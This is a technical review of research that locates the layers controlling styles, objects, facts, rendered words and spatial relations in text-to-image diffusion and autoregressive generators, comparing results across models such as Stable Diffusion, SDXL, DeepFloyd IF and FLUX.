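Knowing which few layers to change would make it easier to remove an artist's style from an image generator or stop it drawing a former president. Researchers call the search for these layers localisation. The first large attempt on Stable Diffusion found no small set of U-Net layers that was enough to make such changes. Using a different test, researchers later found such sets in several models, but the layers differed between models.

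### Corrupting a word and restoring one layer

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique that others had used to find facts in language models. They worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4, although their later paper refers to it as 1.5. For a caption such as "a photo of an apple in a room", the test has three runs:

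1. The clean run uses the caption as it stands and draws an apple.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of "apple", and the apple disappears.
3. The restored run uses the corrupted caption again, but copies one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the apple comes back, the layer counts as a causal state for it. The size of the effect for layer i is

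$$\text{effect}_i = \left|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored},i},\, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},\, c)\,\right|$$

where c is the original caption and x a generated picture. To decide how high a CLIP score had to be, the researchers had people judge restored pictures for ten prompts per attribute. They then ran the test on 1,344 captions about objects, styles, colours and actions.

The CLIP text encoder had a single causal state for all four attributes (style, objects, colour and action), which was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. In the U-Net, many different layers could restore a picture, especially in the upsampling half, and the set varied by attribute. The U-Net's first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle block restored only actions. Most other cross-attention layers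 restored nothing, and much of the effect came from self-attention and convolutional layers.

CLIP's left-to-right attention may explain the result in the encoder. Repairing "apple" in an early layer affects the later words and the end marker, but by the late layers the noise has already spread to them.

To check the encoder result, Basu and colleagues changed one weight matrix in that first layer. For prompts about the president of the United States, the images' CLIP score for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their score for Joe Biden, then president, rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Edits to the encoder's later self-attention layers did not have the intended effect. But a model edited to remove Van Gogh's style could still produce it from the prompt "Starry Night painting", and one edited to replace the Eiffel Tower still included it in scenes of Paris. The edit had broken the link from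 a name to its image, but the U-Net could still generate the image.

The U-Net results are harder to interpret as a map of stored knowledge. The clean run is already generating an apple, so an activation copied from it may contain part of that image. Even when the researchers replaced the entire caption with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one, restoring a single convolutional layer could still bring the object back. Information about the apple passes through that layer, but the model's knowledge of what apples look like may be stored elsewhere.

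### Where causal tracing stopped working

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) applied the test to newer models. They found the single encoder state in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but not in SDXL or DeepFloyd IF. SDXL combines two CLIP-type encoders and DeepFloyd uses T5, so they inferred that the state appears only when a CLIP encoder is the model's only text encoder. That fits the four models, though they differ in more than their encoders.

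The distribution of causal states in the U-Net also varied between models. They were densely spread in the Stable Diffusion versions and sparse in SDXL, where only about 5 per cent of layers could restore a picture. DeepFloyd had no strong causal states, but its U-Net may still store information about objects and styles. The test restores one layer while every other layer still works from the corrupted prompt, so it can miss information that several layers have to supply together.

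### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

The same paper introduced LocoGen, which leaves the prompt intact and gives a different one to a few cross-attention layers. To find where Stable Diffusion controls Van Gogh's style, it works as follows:

1. Choose a window of m adjacent cross-attention layers.
2. Give those layers the encoder's vectors for "a painting" and all the others the vectors for "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
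3. Generate pictures for a set of such prompts and calculate their average CLIP score.
4. Slide the window along the network and keep the position with the strongest effect.
5. Use the smallest m for which that effect passes a threshold.

With c for the original prompt's vectors, c′ for the substitute's and j for the first layer in the window, the keys in layer l are

$$K_l = \begin{cases} c'\,W_l^K & \text{if } j \le l \le j+m-1 \\ c\,W_l^K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

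and the values change in the same way. For styles and objects, the best window is the one that most reduces the match with the original prompt. For facts, it is the one that most increases the match with the updated answer, such as "Joe Biden".

LocoGen's success in cross-attention layers is consistent with the earlier finding that most of them restored nothing, because a layer may be necessary without being sufficient. Causal tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough when the rest of the network has a corrupted prompt. LocoGen's style test checks whether the rest of the network can still produce the style when a few layers lack the artist's name.

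The table gives the first layer of the best window in each model.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Styles | Objects | Facts | Window size (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 3, but 2 for styles in the main text |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 | 3 for styles, 5 for objects, 3 or 5 for facts |
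| DeepFloyd IF | 22 | 12 for Van Gogh, 16 for Monet | Depends on the prompt | 6 for the British monarch, 12 for the US president | 3 |

The layer counts come from the paper's appendix, which lists key and value matrices separately, so its 32 entries for Stable Diffusion 1.5 correspond to 16 layers. The window sizes are less certain because the main text, a figure caption and the appendix give different values. The appendix lists a single value of 5 for SDXL.

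Window size affects how distinct the locations are. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a window of two puts objects in layers 6 and 7 and styles in layers 8 and 9, with no overlap. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, a window of three puts facts in layers 7 to 9 and objects in layers 8 to 10, which share two layers. LocoGen also searches only adjacent layers, so it would miss a group scattered across the network. For five layers of SDXL, it considers 66 of about 12 million possible sets.

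The layer numbers that control styles, objects and facts do not carry over from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to SDXL. The order of objects and styles is slightly more consistent. Objects come before styles in both models, at 38 and 50 per cent of the way through the cross-attention layers in version 1.5 and at 21 and 64 per cent in SDXL. But objects and styles start at the same layer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and the layers for facts match those for objects in version 1.5 and those for styles in SDXL.

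Human ratings suggest that the control is often partial. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures, 33 from each model except DeepFloyd, and rated from 1 to 5 how far the swap had changed the attribute. Basu and colleagues count every rating above 1 as a success, which gives a success rate of 92.6 per cent. Ratings of 4 or 5 made up 87 per cent for facts, 62 per cent for objects and 38 per cent for styles. Across models, the share of these higher ratings ranged from 43 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 62 per cent for OpenJourney.

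DeepFloyd is the clearest exception. Two painters' styles have different locations in the model, while Van Gogh's style shares a location with the US president. Some window of layers will always work best for a given prompt, so the evidence that a layer controls "style" comes from finding the same window for many artists, which doesn't happen in DeepFloyd. Editing the models' weights at the identified locations also worked in the other four models but produced meaningless pictures in DeepFloyd.

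### Does the architecture or the training data fix the location?

OpenJourney is a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on pictures from Midjourney, a commercial image generator. The same layers control styles, objects and facts in OpenJourney as in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the location of these layers depends more on architecture than on training or fine-tuning data.

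The comparison supports only part of that claim. OpenJourney started from Stable Diffusion's weights, so it may have inherited the locations. The match shows that a round of fine-tuning on new pictures doesn't move them, but not where they would be if the same U-Net had been trained from scratch on different data.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has nearly the same U-Net as 1.5 and learned from a similar amount of data, but it controls objects and facts from different layers than 1.5 does. The team suggests that the new text encoder may be responsible. However, the locations differ by only one or two layers, and two training runs of the same model might differ by as much. To find out, someone would have to train the same model at least twice from different random starting weights.

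### Choices that the prompt leaves open

LocoGen can only locate the layers that control attributes specified in the prompt. If the prompt is "a photo of flowers", Stable Diffusion also determines their colour, but there is no colour word to swap. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control such unspecified attributes in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a person", used an automatic classifier to label the person's apparent gender, age or race, and trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict that label.

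Activations just after self-attention layers predicted the outcome better than those just after cross-attention layers, with the best results near the middle of the U-Net. To test whether changing these activations would change the outcome, the team shifted them at two to four layers along the direction that separated the labels. They measured bias as the distance between the actual mix of people and a reference mix, where zero is a perfect match. This distance fell from 0.56 to 0.09 for gender, from 0.75 to 0.13 for age and from 0.56 to 0.27 for race.

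Even within one model, the layers that control gender may depend on whether the prompt mentions it. Swapping prompts shows which layers use instructions from the text, but Stable Diffusion seems to determine details the prompt leaves out largely in other layers. A comparison between models would therefore have to use the same kind of prompt in each.

### Ranking the blocks of diffusion transformers

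LocoGen needs a full set of pictures for every window. Zarei and colleagues avoid this by ranking blocks by the attention contribution of a concept's tokens, averaged over image positions, prompts and random seeds. They then withhold the concept from the K highest-scoring blocks. If the concept is Albert Einstein, for example, those blocks receive a prompt about "a person".

They applied this to PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX with 1,279 concepts in six categories: artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. Styles make up 1,108 of the concepts.

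A concept's location depended on its category as well as on the model. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks faded much faster than animals as K increased. Withholding a copyrighted character from 2 of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score, which did not happen consistently in the other models.

Even within one model, the number of blocks that control artistic style varies by artist. In PixArt-α, withholding the artist's name from 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the style for about 80 per cent of artists, but Picasso typically took 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh about 12. Abstract, simple styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones, although this pattern comes from GPT-4o's descriptions of the groups of artists.

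Removing Van Gogh's style took 12 blocks, whereas 2 layers were enough for LocoGen in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models use cross-attention, so joint attention is not the reason for the difference. Part of it may come from how the studies defined success. Zarei and colleagues counted a style as gone only when the picture was about as far from the original style as one made without the artist's name in the prompt. The LocoGen study counted a large drop in CLIP score as success, although people often still saw some of the style.

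The researchers also compared their ranking with an exhaustive search in PixArt-α, using windows of six adjacent blocks much as LocoGen does.

| Effect of withholding the style | Best of 28 windows | Six blocks with the highest contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in CLIP score | 0.0232 | 0.0194 |
| Fall in style similarity | 0.0812 | 0.0700 |

The ranking achieves only about 85 per cent of the search's effect, even though it can use any six blocks and the search can use only neighbouring ones, but it needs about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The blocks with the largest contributions are therefore good candidates, but they are not always the ones that most affect the picture.

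### Content and colour in FLUX

In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the prompt swap to FLUX. They ran two prompts separately, recorded the text vectors at every block, and fed the second prompt's vectors to chosen blocks of a third run. One set of prompts changed the object and another changed its colour, with 100 pictures for each. The table shows how often the new object or colour appeared.

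| Blocks with the second prompt | New object | New colour |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 (all double-stream blocks) | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 (all single-stream blocks) | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that early single-stream blocks control content and later ones control style. However, their "style" prompts varied only the colour, so the table doesn't directly show which blocks control styles such as Van Gogh's or Monet's. The order is similar in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, where objects also come first, but the ranges here are much wider, with 10 blocks for content and 28 for colour.

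The zeros in the first row seem to conflict with other evidence. Shin and colleagues found the best word-to-region maps of FLUX.1-dev in double-stream blocks, and Mazur and colleagues could make a cat disappear from FLUX.1[schnell] images by suppressing text features there. The results probably differ because, after the swap in blocks 1 to 19, the 38 single-stream blocks receive the original prompt's vectors again and can reverse the change. A suppressed feature isn't replaced in this way, so its absence can carry on into later blocks. The zeros therefore show that the later blocks don't need the earlier blocks' information about the object, but the double-stream blocks may still contribute in a normal run.

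This complication affects other studies of MM-DiTs but doesn't arise in Stable Diffusion, whose text vectors stay fixed. Zarei and colleagues overwrite the text vectors that enter the chosen blocks of FLUX. Unless the original vectors are restored afterwards, all later blocks also use the neutral prompt, and an effect attributed to two blocks may involve many more. Two studies that both report swapping the prompt in block 20 may therefore have carried out quite different interventions.

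Even two MM-DiTs can respond differently to the same intervention. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) weakened one component of the internal representations block by block to make pictures more varied. In both Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, the attributes that changed depended on the block, but the links between blocks and attributes did not map one-to-one between the two models. In FLUX.1-dev, these links were clearest for texture and colour.

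### The layers that spell words

The most consistent localisation so far is for words that appear in the picture, such as the writing on a road sign. In *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied SDXL, DeepFloyd IF and Stable Diffusion 3, which take in the prompt through different kinds of attention. SDXL uses cross-attention, Stable Diffusion 3 uses joint attention, and DeepFloyd IF, although usually grouped with SDXL, has hybrid layers like Imagen's.

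LocoGen's swap works in SDXL and DeepFloyd. In Stable Diffusion 3, layer 10 normally receives vectors that earlier layers have already altered, so vectors straight from the encoder would not match its usual input. The researchers instead ran the model with the new prompt, stored the text keys and values at each layer, and copied them into the matching layer of the original run, leaving the image's keys and values unchanged. They used text-recognition software to check which word the picture contained.

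| Model | Layers that control the word | Attention layers in total | Share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 55, 56, 57 | 70 | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 17 | 22 | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 10 | 24 | 0.23% |

In the two U-Nets, the layers are nearly four fifths of the way through, on the upsampling side. In Stable Diffusion 3, the layer is before the halfway point, close to layer 9, where *Seg4Diff* found the best maps and the greatest sensitivity to the prompt.

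The team varied the number of layers in SDXL to test the benefit of localisation. The first score below measures how well the characters in the picture match the new word, and it starts above zero because different words share letters. The second measures structural similarity to the original picture, with 1 meaning identical.

| SDXL layers with the new prompt | Match with the new word | Similarity to the original picture |
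|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| 55–56 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 55–57 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10 layers | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 30 layers | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| All 70 | 0.34 | 0.72 |

Intervening on three layers changes the word almost as well as intervening on all 70, and disturbs the picture far less. Intervening on layer 55 alone has almost no effect, so someone looking for a single decisive layer could easily have wrongly concluded that it was irrelevant.

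These layers also seem unaffected by the rest of the prompt. When the researchers gave them a prompt with both a new word and a new setting, such as a book cover instead of a road sign, all three models produced a picture with the new word in the old setting. In SDXL, training only these three layers also improved spelling more than training any other set of three the researchers tested. Training some of those other sets made spelling worse.

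LocoGen found no fixed location for styles or facts in DeepFloyd, so it is surprising that one layer controlled the word written in the image across the whole set of prompts. The lack of a stable location for one kind of content is therefore weak evidence about whether another kind has one.

The style of lettering is controlled differently from its spelling. In Stable Diffusion 3, changing layer 10 alone did not turn plain writing into neon, graffiti, handwriting or comic lettering, and neither did changing any other single layer. Changing the style required altering at least 7 of the 24 layers, which also changed the background considerably.

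### Which kind of transfer the results support

| Result | Method transfer | Finding transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing in the text encoder | Partial: it finds no single state in SDXL or DeepFloyd | Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.1 only |
| LocoGen in U-Nets | Yes, though in DeepFloyd only prompt by prompt | A few layers control an attribute in four models; which layers they are changes |
| Ranking by attention contribution | Yes, in PixArt-α, SANA and FLUX | Some blocks matter more than others; their positions and number change |
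| Prompt swap in FLUX | Yes, after adaptation to changing text vectors | Weak: objects come before colour, but artistic style is untested |
| Localisation of rendered words | Yes, across three kinds of attention | Strong: one to three layers control spelling in all three models |

None of these results shows that the models use the same mechanism. A successful swap shows that replacing the text in certain layers changes the picture, but not what those layers do with the text. Layer 17 of DeepFloyd and layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 3 might both pass on the identity of each letter, or one might select a whole word that later layers then spell out. Swaps would identify the same layers in either case. The two processes should give different results when the substitute changes only one letter of a word, or when the model has to write a nonsense word that wasn't in its training data.

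## How far does the text encoder decide which mechanism a model learns?

Text encoders may explain some of the differences between models. Basu and colleagues found a single causal state in the encoder only in models that used CLIP alone to encode text. But released models differ in too many other ways to settle this, so researchers would need to train models that differ only in their encoder.

*A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 text encoders across 27 models, all trained with the U-Net design of Stable Diffusion 2 on the same 46 million captioned pictures. GPT-4o judged how well the models' images matched 1,600 prompts. On prompts about spatial relations, the model with CLIP scored 0.61 out of 1 and the one with T5 scored 0.74. The model with Mistral-7B, a language model, scored 0.67 when the U-Net received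 the vectors from Mistral's last layer and 0.78 when it received a normalised average over all layers. The choice of layers can therefore matter almost as much as the choice of encoder.

*i1* (2026), an open recipe for training image generators, also found competitive encoders among both T5-style models and ordinary language models. These results concern performance, and two models with the same score may still use their encoders quite differently.

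### Two shapes on a grey canvas

Wang, Fan and Pan looked for such differences in models small enough to trace (*Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, CVPR 2026). They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each 128 pixels wide, of two shapes on a grey background. One shape was red and the other blue, and each was a circle, square or triangle. Captions such as "red square is above blue circle" gave the first object's position relative to the second. Their wording varied, and they often left out the colours. The tests covered eight relations, including "left" and "lower right".

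The denoisers followed the PixArt design, with cross-attention and fixed word vectors. The largest had 12 layers with 12 heads each. The main comparison used three ways of encoding the prompt:

- **T5**, pretrained and frozen. Each token's vector reflects the rest of the sentence.
- **Random token embeddings.** Each token has a fixed random vector, to which the researchers added a code for its place in the sentence. The vector for "above" contains nothing about the neighbouring words.
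- **Random embeddings without the position code.**

With random embeddings and positions, the largest model drew the right objects in the right relation in 84 per cent of pictures, compared with 81 per cent with T5. Nearly all the failures were errors in the objects' shapes or colours. When those were correct, both models got the relation right more than 98 per cent of the time.

Without positions, the figure was 21 per cent. That model receives an unordered bag of words, so it can't distinguish "red square above blue circle" from "blue circle above red square". It paired shapes with colours correctly in 41 per cent of pictures and got the relation right in half of those, about what guessing would produce.

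### Ten million attention maps

To find the heads responsible, Wang, Fan and Pan needed a way to summarise attention across denoising steps. For each of 96 prompts they generated 49 pictures in 14 steps and calculated what they call an attention synopsis:

1. Find the objects in each finished picture and mark the image positions they cover.
2. Group the prompt's words by role, such as first shape, relation or colour.
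3. For every head and step, add up the attention from one object's positions to one group of words.
4. Average the totals over the steps, which leaves one number per head.

In symbols, the score of head h in layer l is

$$S_{l,h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} m_i\, w_j\, A^{l,h,t}_{ij}$$

where A is the attention weight from image position i to word j at step t, m marks the object's positions, and w is 1 for words in the group and 0 for the rest. DAAM pools the heads and keeps the positions. The synopsis does the opposite, so a specialised head stands out instead of vanishing into an average. Averaging over steps is reasonable here because the maps change smoothly, but it hides when a head is active, so the team also examined the selected heads step by step.

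To check that the heads use the words they attend to, the researchers removed individual heads' attention to chosen words and measured the effect on the pictures.

### Random embeddings: two heads in sequence

In the model with random embeddings, one head, head 8 in layer 2, dominated the attention from the first object to the relation words. It was active from the first step, when the image was still pure noise, so it couldn't have been responding to a visible object. Wang, Fan and Pan multiplied the codes for image positions by the head's query matrix and the vectors for relation words by its key matrix. The resulting scores formed a gradient across the canvas, rising towards the top for "above". The map for "below and right" was the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

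The head thus marks the region where the first object belongs. Head 3 in layer 4 then links each object's positions to its shape word, mostly during steps 4 to 8.

Removing the first head's attention to relation words cut relation accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent. Removing the second head's attention to shape words cut shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. The same change in other heads had little effect. The model retained some ability in both cases, so these two heads are not the whole mechanism.

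In a further test, the team added the relation head's output to bare position codes and gave the result to the object head in place of real image features. The object head attended to "square" in the marked region. Without the marks, its attention showed no clear pattern. This is stronger evidence of a two-stage process than either removal, because it shows that the second head can use the first head's output.

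The relation heads also appeared in two smaller versions of the model, but not in the smallest, which had three layers and got only 9 per cent of pictures right.

### T5 and CLIP: the relation is in the second shape word

The synopsis showed no clear relation head in the T5 model. Wang, Fan and Pan then masked one word at a time after encoding. Masking the relation words, colours or fillers had little effect. Masking the second shape word ("circle" in "red square is above blue circle") lowered accuracy on shapes, colour pairing and relations by 50 per cent. Masking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15 per cent. Masking the end marker ruined the pictures.

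T5 had already mixed the relation into the vector for "circle". To isolate it, the researchers modelled that vector as a sum:

$$V^{*}_{\text{shape 2}} = V_{\text{shape 2}} + V_{\text{colour 2}} + V_{\text{shape 1}} + V_{\text{relation}}$$

The relation part accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in T5's vectors and 21 per cent after the denoiser first processed them. The researchers then subtracted the part for "lower left" from the second shape word's vector and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. This shows that the model uses the relation stored in that vector.

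To find the head that uses the relation vectors, the researchers searched the model's weights without generating any images. For each head, they calculated how strongly every image position would attend to each relation vector, then compared the resulting map with an ideal gradient. Head 7 in layer 3 matched the gradient most closely.

The analysis was repeated with the CLIP encoder from SDXL and a smaller, six-layer denoiser. Again, the second shape word mattered most and the relation word hardly mattered. Two heads in the first layer produced the gradients. Removing both lowered relation accuracy towards the one in eight expected from guessing, but also harmed shapes and colours somewhat. Masking the end marker slightly improved the pictures, whereas in the T5 model it had ruined them.

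The random-embedding and T5 models had the same task, training pictures and denoiser design, and almost the same accuracy, yet they used different mechanisms to get the relation into the picture. Similar behaviour and the same denoiser design are therefore not enough to show that a mechanism transfers from one model to another. Attention maps would also mislead here, because a map for "above" explains a good deal about the random-embedding model but very little about the T5 model.

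### What a filler word does

Small changes in wording affected the two mechanisms very differently. The table gives the percentage of pictures that show the right objects in the right relation, for the largest denoiser with each encoder.

| Form of the prompt | Random embeddings | T5 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "square is above circle" (as in training) | 84 | 81 | 76 |
| "square is above the circle" | 86 | 50 | 78 |
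| "square above circle" | 82 | 61 | 76 |
| "square above the circle" | 84 | 40 | 77 |
| "the square is above the circle" | 83 | 53 | 79 |

With "the" before the second object, the T5 model drew the right shapes and colours slightly more often but put them in the wrong places. On average, the first object landed 34 pixels too far to the left relative to the second. Wang, Fan and Pan found that this happens because adding "the" shifts the second shape word's vector in directions that the denoiser uses for spatial relations. Random embeddings avoid this because an extra word changes only the positions of later words in the prompt.

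They conclude that reading the object and the relation from a single word is a brittle solution. But the CLIP column shows that the CLIP model also relies on the second shape word, and "the" does not harm it. Mixing information into one token therefore can't be enough to cause the collapse. How far and in which direction each encoder moves that token when the wording changes must also matter.

The training captions may also be part of the cause. They never put "the" before a shape, so the denoiser was never trained to ignore the shift that adding the word causes. Ordinary captions would contain many such variations.

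### From toy pictures to released models

Captions built from three shapes, two colours and one sentence pattern are unusually predictable. In a caption this short, the second shape word can carry almost all the information the denoiser needs. This shortcut may not exist for a prompt with six objects.

Wang, Fan and Pan made a limited check on PixArt-Sigma, a released model with T5 and cross-attention. It got objects and relations right at a nontrivial rate for only 8 of 30 pairs of objects. They masked words in the prompt it handled best, "A dog is on the left of a human", and found the spatial information mostly in the relation word and partly in the nouns. They consider this consistent with the toy results. However, the toy T5 model hardly needed the relation word, so in this respect PixArt-Sigma is more like the model with random embeddings. One prompt isn't enough to settle this. They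 also found three candidate heads in PixArt-Sigma but did not report removing them.

According to the paper's project page, the text encoder, not the diffusion backbone, determines which mechanism a model learns. The experiments support the claim about the encoder but not the one about the backbone, because the team varied the backbone's size but not its type. All the toy models use cross-attention, whereas an MM-DiT could pass information about the relation from one word to another after encoding.

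*Follow the Flow* provides evidence from released models that encoders distribute meaning differently. It tested whether a single token of a phrase, with all the others masked, was enough for the model to draw the object. For 11 per cent of phrases in FLUX.1[schnell], which uses T5, no single token was enough. The figure was 55 per cent in SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP, because CLIP puts so much of the meaning in its end marker. SANA's encoder also reads from left to right, but it has no such dominant marker, and the meaning of a phrase usually sits in the phrase's last token.

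The encoder can also cause a model to misread a phrase. Given "bats fly around a baseball stadium", a model may draw baseball bats. *Follow the Flow* assembled 110 prompts likely to provoke such mistakes. Replacing the vectors for the misread phrase with vectors encoded without the rest of the sentence reduced errors from 79 to 20 per cent in FLUX.1[dev] and from 94 to 14 per cent in FLUX.1[schnell]. The denoiser was unchanged, so these mistakes mostly began in the encoder.

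### When padding carries part of the picture

*Padding Tone* tested whether six models use the padding tokens that follow a short prompt. The researchers wrote 500 prompts and generated ten pictures from each. They also encoded a prompt made entirely of padding to get "clean" vectors, which contain no information from any real prompt.

In the first test, they changed the encoder's output by replacing either the prompt's words or its padding with clean padding, then generated a picture from the result. If the prompt's original padding alone still produces the requested scene, the encoder must have encoded information about the scene in it. The table shows KID, which measures how far the altered pictures are from those made with the full prompt, with lower values meaning closer pictures.

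| Model | Text encoder | Attention | KID, words only | KID, padding only | Where padding matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | Cross-attention | 0.02 | 31.09 | Nowhere |
| SDXL | Frozen | Cross-attention | – | – | Nowhere |
| LDM | Trained with the denoiser | Cross-attention | 0.88 | 4.53 | In the encoder |
| LLaMA-UNet | Adapted to image generation | Cross-attention | 7.37 | 0.48 | In the encoder |
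| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | Joint attention | 0.01 | 15.74 | In the denoiser |
| FLUX.1[schnell] | Frozen | Joint attention | 0.01 | 14.52 | In the denoiser |

In LLaMA-UNet, which joins the language model LLaMA to a U-Net, the padding alone reproduced the original pictures better than the words did. The first fifth of the padding carried the most information. Reducing the strength of LLaMA's image training made the model use fewer padding tokens, so this training is at least part of the reason. To predict where the meaning will be, we therefore need to know both which encoder a model uses and whether it was trained together with the image generator.

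In the second test, the researchers looked for information that enters the padding later, inside the denoiser. They ran the full prompt and the clean padding side by side. Before every attention block, at every step, they replaced either the words or the padding of the full prompt with clean padding. The scores they report for this test come from FLUX.1[schnell].

| Text tokens kept | Similarity to the original picture | Match with the prompt |
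|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Words only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.46 | 0.10 |

In FLUX.1, padding tokens carry almost no information when they leave the text encoder, but after the denoiser has processed them, they can restore part of the image. This is possible because joint attention updates the padding tokens along with the word tokens.

For a prompt about a cosy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch, padding alone produced a cosy style but not the requested scene. The researchers suggest that padding holds visual detail while the words hold most of the meaning. Removing the padding changed the picture without lowering its score for matching the prompt, which fits this explanation.

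Methods that draw attention maps only for the words of a prompt can miss influence that passes through the padding. In FLUX.1, a ten-token prompt leaves about 500 text positions for padding. If "cosy" influences the image, the image influences the padding, and patches later attend to the padding, the map for "cosy" does not show the last step. *Padding Tone* found that many padding tokens in FLUX.1 receive high attention from the main objects, and *Seg4Diff* found the same in Stable Diffusion 3 with a prompt that contained only padding.

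### Chat-template tokens in newer models

Several recent generators use a chat model as their text encoder, which adds another kind of token with no content of its own. Qwen-Image formats each prompt as a conversation. After encoding, it discards the tokens before the prompt but keeps the five after it: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the next one, the word "assistant" and two line breaks.

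In *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the image's attention to text. With GenEval's short prompts, these five template tokens received 76 per cent of it, and the prompt itself received 24 per cent. With prompts ten times as long, the template tokens' share fell to 29 per cent, but each one still received about seven times as much attention as a word did.

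The template tokens are attention sinks, but they carry little information at the encoder's output. Swapping in the template tokens from a different prompt left the object unchanged. Replacing them with an average over 100 prompts usually left it unchanged too, although a few images lost the requested object and showed a generic human portrait, which the model also draws from an empty prompt.

Inside the denoiser, things look different. The researchers blocked the template tokens' attention to the prompt, and an apple remained an apple. When they blocked their attention to the image instead, the apple was lost after only the first two blocks. Blocking the first block alone did little. Li, Li and colleagues infer a roundabout route:

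1. In the first block, image patches take in the object's identity from the prompt.
2. In the second block, template tokens pick up that identity from the patches.
3. In later blocks, patches read it back from the template tokens.

They call the template tokens registers, meaning places where the model stores information for later use.

A second experiment transplanted attention heads from a run for "a banana" into a run for "an apple". Starting with the heads that attended least to the prompt produced a banana after about 18 per cent of the model's 1,440 heads had been transplanted, whereas starting with those that attended most did not produce one. This shows that reading the prompt and determining the object are largely separate functions. It doesn't show that the template tokens hold the object's identity, because the transplanted heads also brought over queries, keys and values from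 the banana's image patches.

When the researchers transplanted only the template tokens' queries, keys and values, the apple soon disappeared but no banana took its place. They accept that the prompt tokens and, in particular, the image patches carry part of the object's identity. The template tokens seem necessary for keeping the object but not enough to specify it. These experiments also used a fast version of the model and a single denoising step, so they give little evidence of how the route changes over a full run.

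Li, Li and colleagues ran a pruning test that covered more of the process, switching off 288 heads during the last four fifths of denoising. The GenEval score, normally 76.1, fell to 75.5 when they switched off the heads that attended most to the prompt, 69.6 for those that attended most to the template, and 51.3 for a random selection. The heads with the most convincing word maps may therefore be among the least important late in denoising. The random result shows that heads outside both groups matter a great deal. Many of these probably connect image patches to one another, since switching off even a few such heads broke the picture into incoherent pieces.

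The attention pattern recurs in other models with chat-based encoders. Template tokens receive 92 per cent of the image's attention to text in FLUX.2 and 67 per cent in Krea-2-Turbo, and the head transplants gave similar results in both. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 have no template tokens because their encoders, CLIP and T5, don't use a chat format. Padding in these models may serve a similar purpose, since it also starts nearly empty and gains content inside the denoiser. But *Padding Tone* didn't test whether that content comes directly from the words or through the image, so the mechanism may differ.

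## Do the findings extend to autoregressive and unified multimodal generators?

Only a few of the findings have been properly tested outside diffusion models. In autoregressive generators, as in diffusion models, attention among image positions carries layout information, and some heads respond to the prompt far more than others. The evidence for word-to-region maps is weaker because it consists of example pictures that support different conclusions.

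### One pass over the picture

LlamaGen is a simple case of next-token generation. T5 encodes the prompt, the resulting vectors go at the start of a sequence, and a transformer then chooses image tokens one at a time from a fixed codebook. With c for the prompt and z_i for the i-th of N image tokens, the probability of a picture is

$$p(z \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(z_i \mid z_{<i},\, c)$$

A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Janus-Pro works under a similar constraint, filling a 24 × 24 grid row by row, so in a landscape it generates the sky before the ground. Like Infinity's scales, its tokens don't change once generated.

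The closest equivalent of a DAAM map is the attention weight that each image position gives to a word. Each position attends to the word only once per head and layer, so there are no denoising steps to add up. But the softmax also covers all earlier image tokens, whose number grows as the image is generated. With a 20-token prompt and equal scores, the text would get 20/21 of the attention (95 per cent) at the first image token and 20/596 (3 per cent) at the last. A raw map for "dog" would therefore fade from top to bottom even if every patch matched the word equally well. The map would also be shifted by one position, because the model predicts each token from the position before it.

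Attention maps in *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) show that these models rely mainly on nearby image tokens and the prompt. The paper argues that the causal mask limits how much of the overall image the model can take into account.

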